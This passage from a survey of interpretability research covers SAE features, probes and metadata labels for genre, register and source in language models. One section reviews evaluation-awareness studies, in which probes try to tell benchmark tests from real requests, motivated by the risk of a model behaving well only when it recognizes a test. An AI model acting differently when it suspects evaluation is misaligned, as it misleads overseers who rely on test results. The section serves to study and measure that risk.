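The researchers trained temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. Reconstruction was only slightly worse than with standard SAEs. They then trained probes on the features to identify the subject of multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU test and to identify which question a token came from. Probes on the temporal SAE beat probes on standard SAEs at both tasks. When the researchers replaced the comparison term with a plain penalty on change, the accuracy of probes using five features fell by about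 7 points for subject and 10 for question identity, so the comparison term accounts for a good part of the gain.

Bhalla and colleagues also spliced together a biology exam question, an 1832 letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The strongest features switched on and off near the joins, though some features stayed active into the next, unrelated text. Activations in the biology question rose and fell with each answer option, which is an effect of format. The passages differ in topic, genre and layout all at once, so we can't tell from the switching which of these the features follow. A better candidate for a genre feature would be active in both exam questions and inactive in the letter and the article.

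A language model labeled one of the SAE's features "legal and formal language" after reading examples that activated it, but such a label guarantees little about what the feature detects. In a data set of paired chat replies where people had marked the better of the two, the feature was more active on the rejected replies. One rejected reply that activated it strongly was a long answer about immigration, full of quotations. Rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and preferred ones 38, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the feature was picking up this difference in length and style. Nothing in the test suggests that the feature would distinguish a contract from a magazine essay.

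### Averaging a turn, or learning how long to remember

A more direct way to get document-level features is to train the SAE on document-level activations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged the residual stream over each message in a chat and trained the SAE on these averages. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and about 1.58 million messages. The code for a normal SAE works unchanged because an average has the same number of dimensions as a single activation.

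Averaging the activations and feeding the result to an ordinary SAE works badly. A linear probe's score on an average equals the average of its scores, but this doesn't hold for an SAE because its encoder sets weak features to zero. The ordinary SAE also was not trained on averages. Its relative error on them was 0.355, against 0.097 for the turn-averaged SAE.

Der and colleagues then measured two abilities that turned out to conflict. To test the first, they gave a language model the descriptions of a message's active features and had it pick that message out of ten. To test the second, they gave it a structured summary of the message, with 24 fields on content, form, voice and function, and had it choose which of two feature lists described the message more completely.

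| Features | Picks the right message out of ten | Wins as the more complete description |
|---|---|---|
| per token, strongest activation anywhere in the message | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| per token, activations summed over the message | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |

Averaging activations over a message discards the rare words that identify it and keeps whatever is spread throughout, such as tone or subject. Taking the strongest activation instead would preserve a convention that appears only once, such as a salutation, so a good detector of letters may need ordinary token-level features.

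The researchers also ran standalone documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens through the turn-averaged SAE, about 150 times the length of its average training message. For a computer graphics paper, the active features included "Academic research abstracts and scientific paper introductions", which describes a kind of document. The ordinary SAE also found features for academic writing, so the turn-averaged SAE did better mainly on topics such as graphics and AI research. For a long financial document, the top feature was "Informational financial and investment advice responses", which has the right topic but describes a chat reply instead of a document. An SAE trained only on chat can only learn features for the kinds of text that chat contains. Der and colleagues hand-picked the shorter examples in their paper to illustrate the contrast, and a language model judged most of the comparisons, but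 turn-averaged features also scored higher on a separate measure based on text embeddings.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let the data decide how long each feature should last. They began by checking ordinary SAEs. After a feature activated, later activations in the same document stayed aligned with its direction, and the alignment faded faster when the researchers joined sentences from unrelated documents. So some information does persist because a document has continuity. In their SAE, each feature *j* has a running state

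h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

where a_j(t) is its activation at token *t* and λ_j is a number between 0 and 1 that training sets. (This λ has no connection with the one in the loss.) The decoder rebuilds each activation from the states. A feature with λ = 0.5 loses half its state in one token without new input, while one with λ = 0.99 takes 69 tokens and one at the upper limit of 0.999 takes about 690. Most features came out fast, with a small tail of slow ones.

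A slow state resembles the running sum of evidence about a document's source that Bayesian updating requires, but it is an average in which older evidence fades. Ideal Bayesian updating would give a patent's first sentence as much weight as its fiftieth. In a slow state, the first sentence's influence decays, which would suit a text that changes genre halfway better than one that keeps the same genre throughout.

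Luo and colleagues compared their method with the temporal SAE on jumpiness, the largest change in each feature from one token to the next. Their figures for the temporal SAE partly contradict those of Bhalla and colleagues.

| Features | Pythia, Bhalla | Pythia, Luo | Gemma, Bhalla | Gemma, Luo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| temporal SAE, high-level | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| temporal SAE, low-level | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
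| persistent SAE, slowest 1% | – | 0.05 | – | 0.03 |
| persistent SAE, fastest half | – | 0.20 | – | 0.18 |

On Gemma the two groups agree. On Pythia, Luo and colleagues found that the high-level features were the less smooth ones, the opposite of what the method intends, so its benefit on small models may depend on details of training. The smoothness of the persistent SAE is partly built in. Rearranging the formula shows that a state moves only (1 − λ) of the distance to the new activation at each token, so a feature with λ = 0.99 moves at most 1% of that distance per token, whatever it tracks.

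The better evidence comes from a test in which MMLU questions from different subjects were joined end to end and a probe predicted the current subject at each token. Choosing features by slowness, without labels, worked nearly as well as choosing them with the subject labels. The slow states have an advantage here because they carry over information from earlier tokens, which the features of an ordinary SAE don't. Luo and colleagues also tried adding a running average to an already trained SAE and report that training features and timescales together did better. A language model's explanations predicted the activations of the slow features less well than those of the fast ones (0.84 against 0.93 on Pythia, 0.79 against 0.89 on Gemma).

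The MMLU subject tests measure topic rather than genre, because every text in them is an exam question. Genre was also constant when Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons that track academic subjects. The temporal and persistent SAEs were trained on the Pile, whose documents have source labels, so a natural next experiment would be to probe the SAEs' slow features for "patent" or "court opinion".

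### Slang and informal register in three languages

*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) used SAE features to look for register. The study examined whether Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model, represents informality separately in each language or in a way that is at least partly shared across languages. It used ready-made SAEs of 131,072 features at layers 9 and 20.

Slang vocabulary would give the answer away, so they chose words with both a literal and a slang sense. In English, *fire* appears in a sentence about a big fire in London and in one calling a movie "straight fire". Because the word is the same each time, a feature that is active on it only in slang must depend on context. The data comprise 2,835 English sentences with 130 such words, 4,527 Hebrew sentences with 18 and 1,259 Russian sentences with 15. GPT-4o-mini labelled each use as slang or literal, and a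 manual check put its precision at 0.92 or higher. At the position of the word, they computed for each feature

Δ_i = P(f_i > 0 | slang) − P(f_i > 0 | literal)

and listed the 100 features with the largest difference for each language. Nine features appeared on all three lists at layer 9, and ten at layer 20. About 210 at each layer appeared on only one list, so most of the signal was specific to a language. To find out how much overlap chance would produce, Kialy and colleagues shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times. The average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was 7.

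No single feature detected slang well. The most precise one described was right 97% of the time it was active, but it was active on only 24% of slang tokens. At layer 20, the shared features' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.152 with one another, about eight times their typical alignment with random features.

For the steering test, the researchers averaged the ten shared directions at layer 20, scaled the result to length 1, and added a multiple α of it to the residual stream at every token the model generated. A negative α should make the text more formal and a positive α less formal. They used 20 sentence openings in nine languages, six of which were not used to find the features. GPT-4o-mini rated each completion's formality from 0 to 1.

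The correlation between steering strength α and formality was negative in every language, from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese. Across the six new languages, average formality fell from 0.548 at α = −150 to 0.245 at α = 100, with most of the change on the informal side. A vector made from random features didn't produce these shifts. The opening "Yo, that party was..." continued with a remark about meeting interesting people under formal steering and with "LIT last night!" under informal steering. Beyond α = 100 the text became incoherent, and about a tenth of the completions switched language, mostly to English.

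This is the clearest case in which adding SAE directions changes a text's register as well as its words, since the output used each language's own slang. It is less certain what the ten features represent. Kialy and colleagues point out that slang is narrower than informal register and that literal and slang uses also differ in meaning and emotion. In their published examples, English *fire* and *sick*, the Hebrew word for fire and the Russian word for gun are all slang for praise, and the steered film reviews in English, Russian and Hebrew read "so good", "awesome" and "really fun". Features for enthusiastic approval could produce part of this pattern, because enthusiasm tends to sound informal. Testing slang words that express contempt or boredom would help to distinguish informality from enthusiasm.

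Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the slang and scored the results, so any peculiarity in its idea of informality would affect both steps in the experiment's favour. Its formality scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.62 in the four languages where the researchers checked.

### Features that give away machine-written text

A text's author can also count as its source. The membership detector of Tang and colleagues may have owed its best scores to signs of machine rewriting. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs directly in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran texts through Gemma-2-2B and through SAEs at four of its layers, and recorded each feature's strongest activation in each document. A logistic regression, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, then classified each text as human- or machine-written.

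The training data came from COLING, a benchmark that pairs human texts with the output of 41 language models. The tests used both similar data and other collections. The scores below are F1, in percent.

| Detector | Similar data | COLING test set | RAID benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 930 counts of grammar, punctuation and style | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
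| SAE features of the fine-tuned detector | 97.5 | 76.1 | 92.5 |
| SAE features of the ordinary base model | 91.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on familiar data but lost 23 points on the COLING test set. The detector built on the ordinary model's features lost under 3, although only its final regression was trained on the task. The ordinary model evidently already contained information that separates machine prose from human prose, much as Mistral-7B contained information about web registers.

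For the ordinary model, the detector's top features on COLING mostly followed topic or domain, such as HTML attributes and the standard text of software licences. These features indicate where a text came from, and they help the detector only because the benchmark's human and machine texts come from different sources. When the researchers trained the SAEs further on the benchmark's texts but left the language model unchanged, the top feature responded to stock phrases chatbots use to decline personal questions.

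Academic peer reviews allow a cleaner comparison because the texts share a genre and differ only in author. Dugan and colleagues compared reviews from two machine learning conferences with versions written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Every trained detector scored close to 100%, including the one that only counts grammar and punctuation, and the researchers suspect flaws in the data.

| Feature description | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
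|---|---|---|
| double colons after bold section headers | 11 | 54,293 (GPT-4o) |
| opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 (Llama) |
| the word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 (Llama) |
| "seem" or "seems" when giving an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| closing parenthesis followed by a period | 45,779 | 30 |

Most of these are habits of formatting or single words. Only the hedging verb *seem* would count as register in Biber's scheme, where it is the main marker of academic hedging. The detector does respond to these features, though. When a language model rewrote reviews to remove one feature at a time, the detector's output changed roughly as its weights predicted, with rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.81. On COLING the correlations were weaker, between 0.36 and 0.62.

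The descriptions may also be too broad. Dugan and colleagues had language models write search patterns from a sample of descriptions and checked the patterns against the features' activations. About half the patterns matched almost perfectly. The rest were too broad, so a feature whose description mentions a word may activate on that word only in narrower contexts. A description such as "academic review feedback" could have the same problem, and is harder to test with a search pattern.

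The detector's accuracy doesn't show that SAEs are better than simpler tools, because the main comparison leaves out a linear probe on the base model's raw activations. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier comparisons, including a 2025 case study by Kantamneni and others, in which classifiers on SAE features only matched ordinary linear probes. Dugan's group names readable evidence as the main benefit, though it also reports that its classifiers outperform neural and stylometric detectors on unfamiliar kinds of text. If the case study's result carries over to genre, someone who already has labelled patents and letters can get as good a classifier from an ordinary probe. The SAE is worth the effort when nobody knows which kinds of text to look for, or when the aim is to see which cues a classifier uses.

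## Format, topic and register as confounds for genre probes

A probe trained to separate patents from magazine articles can score almost perfectly without responding to genre. Patents have numbered claims and magazine articles have ordinary paragraphs, so a probe that detects numbered lines gets nearly every text right. Numbering is then a confound, meaning that it varies with the property under study and the data can't show which of the two the probe is using.

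### Two empty cells

| | Numbered claims | Plain paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | many texts | none |
| Magazine article | none | many texts |

If every patent in a data set has numbered claims and every article is in plain paragraphs, the labels fit "patent" and "numbered" equally well. Adding more texts of the same two kinds doesn't help. Separating genre from format would require patents in plain paragraphs or articles with numbered claims.

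A small calculation shows what a probe does with such data. Suppose genre shifts the activation by *a* along one direction, and format shifts it by *b* along another direction at right angles. Let *g* be +1 for a patent and −1 for an article, and let *f* be +1 for numbered claims and −1 for plain paragraphs. Ignoring everything else, the activation is (ga, fb). The average patent minus the average article is (2a, 2b), and a probe that uses this difference as its direction gives each text a score proportional to

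s = g a² + f b²

With a = 1 and b = 3, ordinary patents score +10 and ordinary articles score −10. A patent in plain paragraphs scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe classifies it as an article almost as confidently as it does an ordinary article. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights finds the same direction here. The probe's output in the empty cells therefore depends on which property shifts the activations more, regardless of which property the researcher meant to label.

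If all four cells contain the same number of texts, format averages out within each genre. The difference between the genre averages becomes (2a, 0), and the score becomes g a², which does not depend on format.

### Is this a test or a real request?

The best-documented experiments of this kind concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. This ability matters for safety because test results would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognized a test. Researchers often look for it by training a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. These two kinds of document differ in layout, register and topic as well as purpose.

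Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, collected prompts for all four combinations of source (test or real request) and layout (benchmark or free-form). The tests in a benchmark layout were questions from MMLU, ARC (school science) and GSM8K. The real requests in a free-form layout were first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The tests in a free-form layout were opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning. For real requests in a benchmark layout, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

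The probes read the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ordinary probe was trained only on benchmark questions and free-form requests, the data set with two empty cells. The paired probe was trained on all four cells. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24.

| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| tests, benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
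| tests, free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| real requests, free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| real requests, benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe followed the layout in every row. Results at the other layers were nearly the same.

Length could have produced a similar result, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113. Devbunova therefore sampled the messages to match the questions' length distribution. DeepSeek had also filled in an answer in some of the rewritten requests. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the ordinary probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. The probe reads only the last token, so a prompt that ends in an answer may look different at that point.

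DeepSeek also rewrote the free-form requests in an impersonal academic tone without changing their layout. The ordinary probe labelled almost none of these as evaluation. When the requests had both the academic tone and the benchmark layout, it labelled 88–91% as evaluation, slightly fewer than with the benchmark layout alone. Devbunova calls the tone "genre", but here it counts as register. Layout and register usually occur together in benchmark questions, and the probe had responded to the layout.

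The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova tested it on a random 20% of prompts from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognize the sources. Only one cell contains text written by DeepSeek, and machine writing is easy to detect in activations. The probe could have learned to label DeepSeek's phrasing as a real request without detecting whether a prompt is a test.

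Devbunova's additional check supports this doubt. Both probes labelled all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing chatbots, as real requests. These prompts are tests in a free-form layout, like the MuTual lines. The paired probe had correctly labelled every MuTual line as a test, but what it learned from them did not carry over to these prompts.

The 94.5% figure also needs careful interpretation, since those prompts count as real requests only because of where they came from. Few people type four lettered answer options into a chatbot unless they are copying an exam question, so a reader with no other information would reasonably suspect a test. The layout confounds measurements of purpose, but it is also legitimate evidence of document type.

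### Matched training pairs

Another way to keep layout out of a probe is to train on pairs of prompts with the same layout. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair indicated a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The probe's direction was the average difference between the two prompts' last-token activations.

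They tested the probe on 100 real chat messages and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated this with ten different samples. They report AUROC (AUC in Tang and colleagues), where 0.5 is chance. The best layer scored above 0.7 in all six models, which ranged from 7 to 49 billion parameters. Random directions did not produce the same separation. But the probe scored below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models.

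The matched pairs control for format only in the probe's training data. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their test prompts differ in topic, style and length, though they think the matched pairs make it unlikely that surface features dominate the direction. The language model's own training data may also lack some combinations of genre and format. If most tests in that data share a typical layout, the model may represent "exam" and "lettered options" along overlapping directions, and a probe trained on wording alone would then respond to layout too.

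A cleaner test would apply a probe trained on matched pairs to all four of Devbunova's cells. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran almost this test on ten Gemma models. The best layers scored between 0.63 and 0.75, with an average of about 0.70, while the average over all layers was about 0.51. Each model has between 25 and 47 layers, so choosing the best one on the test data would raise the score even if no layer had a reliable signal. The result suggests a modest signal beyond layout, but it could be weaker than 0.70 implies.

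Nayan and colleagues also had 37 open models classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use, without any probe. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human readers. On Devbunova's prompts, the best of 32 runs reached 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models scored above 0.9 on tests in benchmark layout and near zero on real requests in the same layout. The models' own answers therefore contain the same mistake as the ordinary probe, so it is not only a flaw of probing.

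In the same study, a logistic-regression probe kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts, even though the model's own accuracy on them fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. Nayan and colleagues take this as evidence that the internal representation persists when surface form changes. But the evidence comes from a single model, and the rewrites only put a paragraph before or after the original prompt, so a probe that recognized the prompt's wording or source would also have scored well. The study also included neutral paraphrases, which are a harder test, but the results for this probe don't cover them.

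In an exploratory part of the study, feature 547 of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-3-1B-Instruct had an average activation of 23.1 on tests and 15.9 on real requests. These averages make it look like a weak detector of tests, but they hide a confound that appears when the cells are separated.

| Average activation of feature 547 | Benchmark layout | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| tests | 1.6 | 44.6 |
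| real requests | 2.7 | 13.8 |
| real requests in an academic tone | 1.0 | 46.6 |

The feature is nearly inactive on all prompts in a benchmark layout. Among free-form prompts, it is as active on real requests written in an academic tone as it is on tests. Layout and register explain this pattern, and the table gives no evidence that purpose has an additional effect.

### Topic within a single genre

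Topic can produce a high probe score even when genre is constant. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., 2025) used arXiv abstracts in computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics. It recorded the last token's activation at every layer of 11 models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Mistral model with 24 billion.

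For each of the 15 pairs of subjects, they fitted a linear classifier (a support vector machine) with a setting that penalizes any error extremely heavily. They called a pair separable if the classifier made no errors on the abstracts. Two of the models separated all 15 pairs at their best layer, and five others separated 13 or 14. The smallest GPT-2 separated none perfectly but averaged 96.7% accuracy. The pair that the models most often failed to separate was computer science and electrical engineering.

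Any labelling of a small enough set of points is linearly separable, so perfect separation would mean little with too few texts. Saglam and colleagues excluded economics and quantitative finance for this reason. The remaining pairs had at least six abstracts per activation dimension, even for the model with the longest vectors. Arbitrary labels usually stop being separable at about two points per dimension, so the result reflects real structure in the data. However, it shows only how well a linear boundary fits those abstracts, and accuracy on new ones could be lower.

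Saglam and colleagues then masked the less common words in steps, assuming that these carry most of the subject matter. In the two larger models they tested, computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable once 10% of the words were masked, while other pairs of fields stayed highly separable up to 50–60%. They suggest that sentence structure and disciplinary habits of language carry some of the information. If so, some of the apparent topic differences between fields are differences in register. Length may also contribute, since the median abstract has 141 tokens in mathematics and 234 in computer science.

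A genre probe would therefore easily separate patents about engines from court opinions about burglary, even if patents and opinions had identical conventions. The texts need to match in topic, and matching only the general field would probably not be enough, because the models separate neighbouring sciences so well.

A much smaller difference can also make texts separable. Saglam and colleagues gave models the same questions with and without an instruction of about 15 tokens to reason step by step. In the later layers, the two versions were separable more consistently than questions on different subjects. A genre probe could likewise rely on a copyright line or website footer that appears in only one genre.

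### Probes for something else, in another register

Register can also interfere with probes trained to detect something else. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones. They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote each question-answer pair in four registers, which gave 4,000 texts.

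The probes were trained on 400 questions in textbook prose and tested on the other 100 in every register. The table shows one question in all four registers. The perplexity column gives an average for each register. Perplexity measures how poorly a reference model predicts the text. The last column gives the drop in AUROC from textbook prose, averaged over four models of two to eight billion parameters.

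| Register | Example | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| textbook | "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" | 8.6 | – |
| patient | "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?" | 13.1 | 0.047 |
| colloquial | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" | 51.6 | 0.079 |
| clinical note | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" | 62.0 | 0.144 |

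Mishra and colleagues put the average loss at 0.095 and call the probes "largely robust" to register, which seems a little generous. The textbook score was 0.775, or 0.275 above chance, so the average loss is about a third of the probe's advantage over guessing, and the loss on clinical notes is about half. Mishra and colleagues also picked the best layer separately for each register, using the test questions. Other ways of choosing a layer gave average losses between 0.080 and 0.160.

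Several checks support the basic result. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.488, about chance. When a different model wrote the texts, the average loss was 0.079. On 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, the probes for the two larger models scored 0.695 and 0.680, but those for the two smaller models scored only 0.606 and 0.542.

The formula for a linear probe helps to explain what register does. If a change of register added the same vector *r* to every activation, each score would change by w · r, since

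w · (h + r) + b = (w · h + b) + w · r

If a change of register shifted every text's score by the same amount, the ranking of correct and wrong answers would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. Only the best threshold would change. For one model, the best threshold did vary from 0.04 to 1.00 across registers, which fits such a shift. But AUROC also fell, so register must also affect correct and wrong answers differently, or blur the difference between them.

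Training on all four registers recovered an average of 0.061 on the three registers other than textbook prose and lowered performance on textbook prose by at most 0.03. Much of the original loss therefore came from the narrow range of the training texts.

Changing the source of the questions hurt the probes more than changing the medical specialty. Probes trained on some specialties lost 0.031 AUROC on others, but the MedQA probes lost 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions. Mishra and colleagues had 100 of the MedMCQA questions rewritten in MedQA's style. AUROC was 0.561 before the rewrite and 0.559 after, so format did not explain the drop. They suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers, but they inferred this only by elimination.

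Format mattered a great deal in Devbunova's experiment but not at all in the one by Mishra and colleagues. The training data may explain the difference, since a probe can learn to rely on a confound only if the confound varies with the label during training. Devbunova's ordinary probe was trained on data in which layout predicted the label. Mishra and colleagues trained their probes on correct and wrong answers in the same layout, so layout could not help to separate them.

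### A sound test for genre

These results suggest a design for testing whether a probe reads genre. Suppose the aim is to separate patents from magazine articles.

- **Paired rewrites.** Each invention appears as a patent and as an article, and each of these appears both with numbered sections and in plain paragraphs. One model rewrites all four versions, so that signs of machine writing don't mark a single cell. Someone has to check the results, because rewriting can change the label. Without an example telling it not to, the generator in the medical study corrected the wrong answers it was supposed to preserve.
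- **Matched topics.** Both genres describe the same inventions, and all versions of one invention stay on the same side of the split between training and test texts.
- **A word-count baseline.** A classifier that sees only how often each token occurs trains on the same texts. The probe's advantage over it is the part of the score that word frequencies can't explain. The comparison matters most for probes on averaged activations, which can come close to counting words themselves.
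- **Held-out sources.** The final test uses patents from another country's office and articles from another magazine. New topics are no substitute for new sources, as the losses of 0.031 and 0.21 in the medical study show. The choice of layer needs its own set of texts, separate from the final test.
- **A causal test.** Researchers ablate the probe's direction and compare the damage to the model's predictions with that from ablating a random direction.

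The causal test should also cover all four combinations of genre and layout. Removing a direction that tracks numbered lines can hurt the model's predictions on ordinary numbered patents, so that damage wouldn't show that the direction tracks genre. Removing a layout direction should hurt predictions on numbered articles about as much as on numbered patents, while removing a genre direction should also hurt predictions on patents in plain paragraphs.

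A failed intervention at one layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a direction. Nayan and colleagues steered models along a direction for tests and measured how well they distinguished tests from real use. In three models, steering at one layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.017. Steering at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered it by 0.123, while a random vector at the same layers changed it by only 0.009. The two experiments used different models, so the number of layers may not be the only cause of the larger effect.

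None of the studies of genre, register or source meets all five conditions. A dash marks a condition that a study's design did not include.

| Study | Layout varied separately | Topics matched | Word-based baseline | Held-out sources | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and Goldberg, five collections | – | – | fixed word vectors and a topic model | – | – |
| Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues, generated text and web registers | – | – | partly, a network with random weights | – | – |
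| Gurnee and colleagues, Pile sources and code | – | – | partly, the same token in several languages | – | removal of single neurons |
| Hicke and Mimno, fiction genres | partly, capitals and punctuation removed | – | classifiers that count words | one novel per genre | – |
| Kialy and colleagues, slang | – | – | partly, the same word in slang and literal uses | six new languages, for steering | steering, with random features as a control |

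The topic column is empty in every row. Sarfati and colleagues came closest by using novels with the same theme, but they tested authorship rather than genre. The macro F1 of 0.98 for Mistral-7B's generated text could therefore come from a probe that uses indentation to identify code, names and past-tense verbs to identify stories, and numbered steps to identify instructions.

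## Pretraining with source labels

A model trained on plain text has to infer what kind of document it is reading. A developer can instead label the source in the training data, for example by putting a website's name before each document. The model then receives *f*, the source in the mixture formula, as an input, so it can predict the next word from p(w | x, f) without having to infer p(f | x). Labels also allow a cleaner experiment than most probes do, because a researcher can change the label without changing the text.

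### Control codes in CTRL

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 GB of text that included Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books, Amazon reviews, news and posts from 45 Reddit forums. They split the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and began each one with a control code, a token that indicates its source. The model therefore learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given its code c.

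The user chooses the code at generation time. With the prompt "A knife", the Horror code produced a first-person stabbing scene, and the Reviews code produced praise for a tool that "does the job well", followed by a rating. With "My neighbor is", the Relationships code produced a complaint about a jerk, and the Legal code produced text about a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool. Topic, register and layout all change together in these examples because a code represents everything that distinguishes one source from another.

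For general web pages, the sequence also contained the page's URL, and the model learned to generate text for URLs that don't exist. An invented CNN URL about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced a story about Bush and Blair when its date was in 2007, Obama and Cameron when it was in 2014, and Trump and May when it was in 2018. The URL set the period and style of the story but didn't make the content correct. The 2007 URL was dated 20 September, by which time Gordon Brown had replaced Blair.

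Keskar and colleagues also used the model to estimate which source a text most resembles. They computed the text's probability under each code and applied Bayes' rule, which gives a probability for each source from the model's outputs instead of its activations. They gave every code the same prior, because the true shares of the training data favoured large sources too heavily. For example, if a sentence is ten times as likely under a small forum's code as under Wikipedia's, but Wikipedia supplies 100 times as much text, the odds are 10 to 1 for Wikipedia with the true shares and 10 to 1 for the forum with equal priors.

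The results were mostly sensible. The opening lines of Shakespeare's first sonnet were closest to Project Gutenberg, and a sentence about a landlord suing for unpaid rent was closest to a legal advice forum. But the method was very sensitive to small changes in the text. The top two sources for "Global warming is a lie." were r/unpopularopinion and r/conspiracy. Without the full stop, they were r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations, and r/science. In a sentence of a few tokens, one punctuation mark can be a large part of the evidence, and forum titles often lack a final full stop. Keskar and colleagues warn that the ranking measures resemblance to a source, not whether a statement is true.

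### Labels for most of training, then none

CTRL always needs a code, which most users would not supply. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, removed that requirement with a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and a blank line before each document. The loss covers only the document's tokens, since training on the URL tokens slightly hurt performance in preliminary runs. For the last 10%, MeCo leaves out the URLs.

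The researchers tested every model on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt and no URL. A model trained with URLs on every document averaged 50.3, against 55.7 for ordinary training. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 37.2 against 64.8. Leaving 10% of the documents unlabelled raised the average to 56.4 when those documents were scattered through training, and to 56.7 when they came at the end.

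The main comparison used models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. MeCo's average score was 56.7, one point above the ordinary model's. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, which is the basis for the claim that MeCo needs 33% less data. MeCo also beat ordinary training at three other model sizes and on two other web corpora, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

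Each of these figures comes from a single training run. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of the ordinary run on three different sets of data and found that the average varied by about 0.1 points. The three runs shared their first 90%, so separate runs probably differ by more. Still, luck is unlikely to explain why all six results were gains.

The labels did not make the model better at predicting unlabelled text. Its perplexity on held-out documents was 13.3, compared with 13.2 after ordinary training, so its gain on the benchmarks must have come from something that average loss doesn't measure.

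### Random strings work as well as real URLs

Gao and colleagues then replaced each website's name with a random string, such as *7dsjuj3a-olp0*, using the same string for every document from that site. The average was again 56.7, so the benefit seems to come mostly from learning which documents share a site rather than from the words in the URL.

The labels have to be fairly specific. Labels that kept only the ending of the address, such as *org*, worked noticeably worse, as did labels that named only the most common sites and marked the rest as unknown. The second result suggests that naming even sites with few documents helps.

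Grouping by content worked too. A language model wrote a short phrase for each document, such as "technology leader biography", and training with these phrases gave an average of 56.6. Its instructions were to consider both topic and genre, with examples including "food blog", "physics textbook" and "gaming forum", so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed. Writing the phrases took about as much computing as the training did, so the method isn't practical.

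The reason grouping helps is unknown. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or may organise its knowledge better. They found no direct evidence for either.

### Choosing a URL for the prompt

The words in a URL hardly affect what the model gains from training, but they matter when someone writes a new URL into a prompt. An invented address such as *factquizmaster.com* can work because its parts resemble those of real addresses, whereas a random string that the model has never encountered would give it no useful information.

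Gao and colleagues made up a suitable URL for each benchmark, without trying alternatives, and put it in front of the questions. The URLs raised the average score of MeCo, the model trained with source labels, from 56.7 to 57.2, and that of the ordinary model from 55.7 to 55.8. The difference between the models is less clear on individual benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, the URL added 1.4 points to MeCo's score and 1.3 to the ordinary model's. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, it added 1.6 and 1.9. Both models lost more than a point on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Web pages often contain addresses, so an ordinary model also has some basis for associating a URL with a kind of text.

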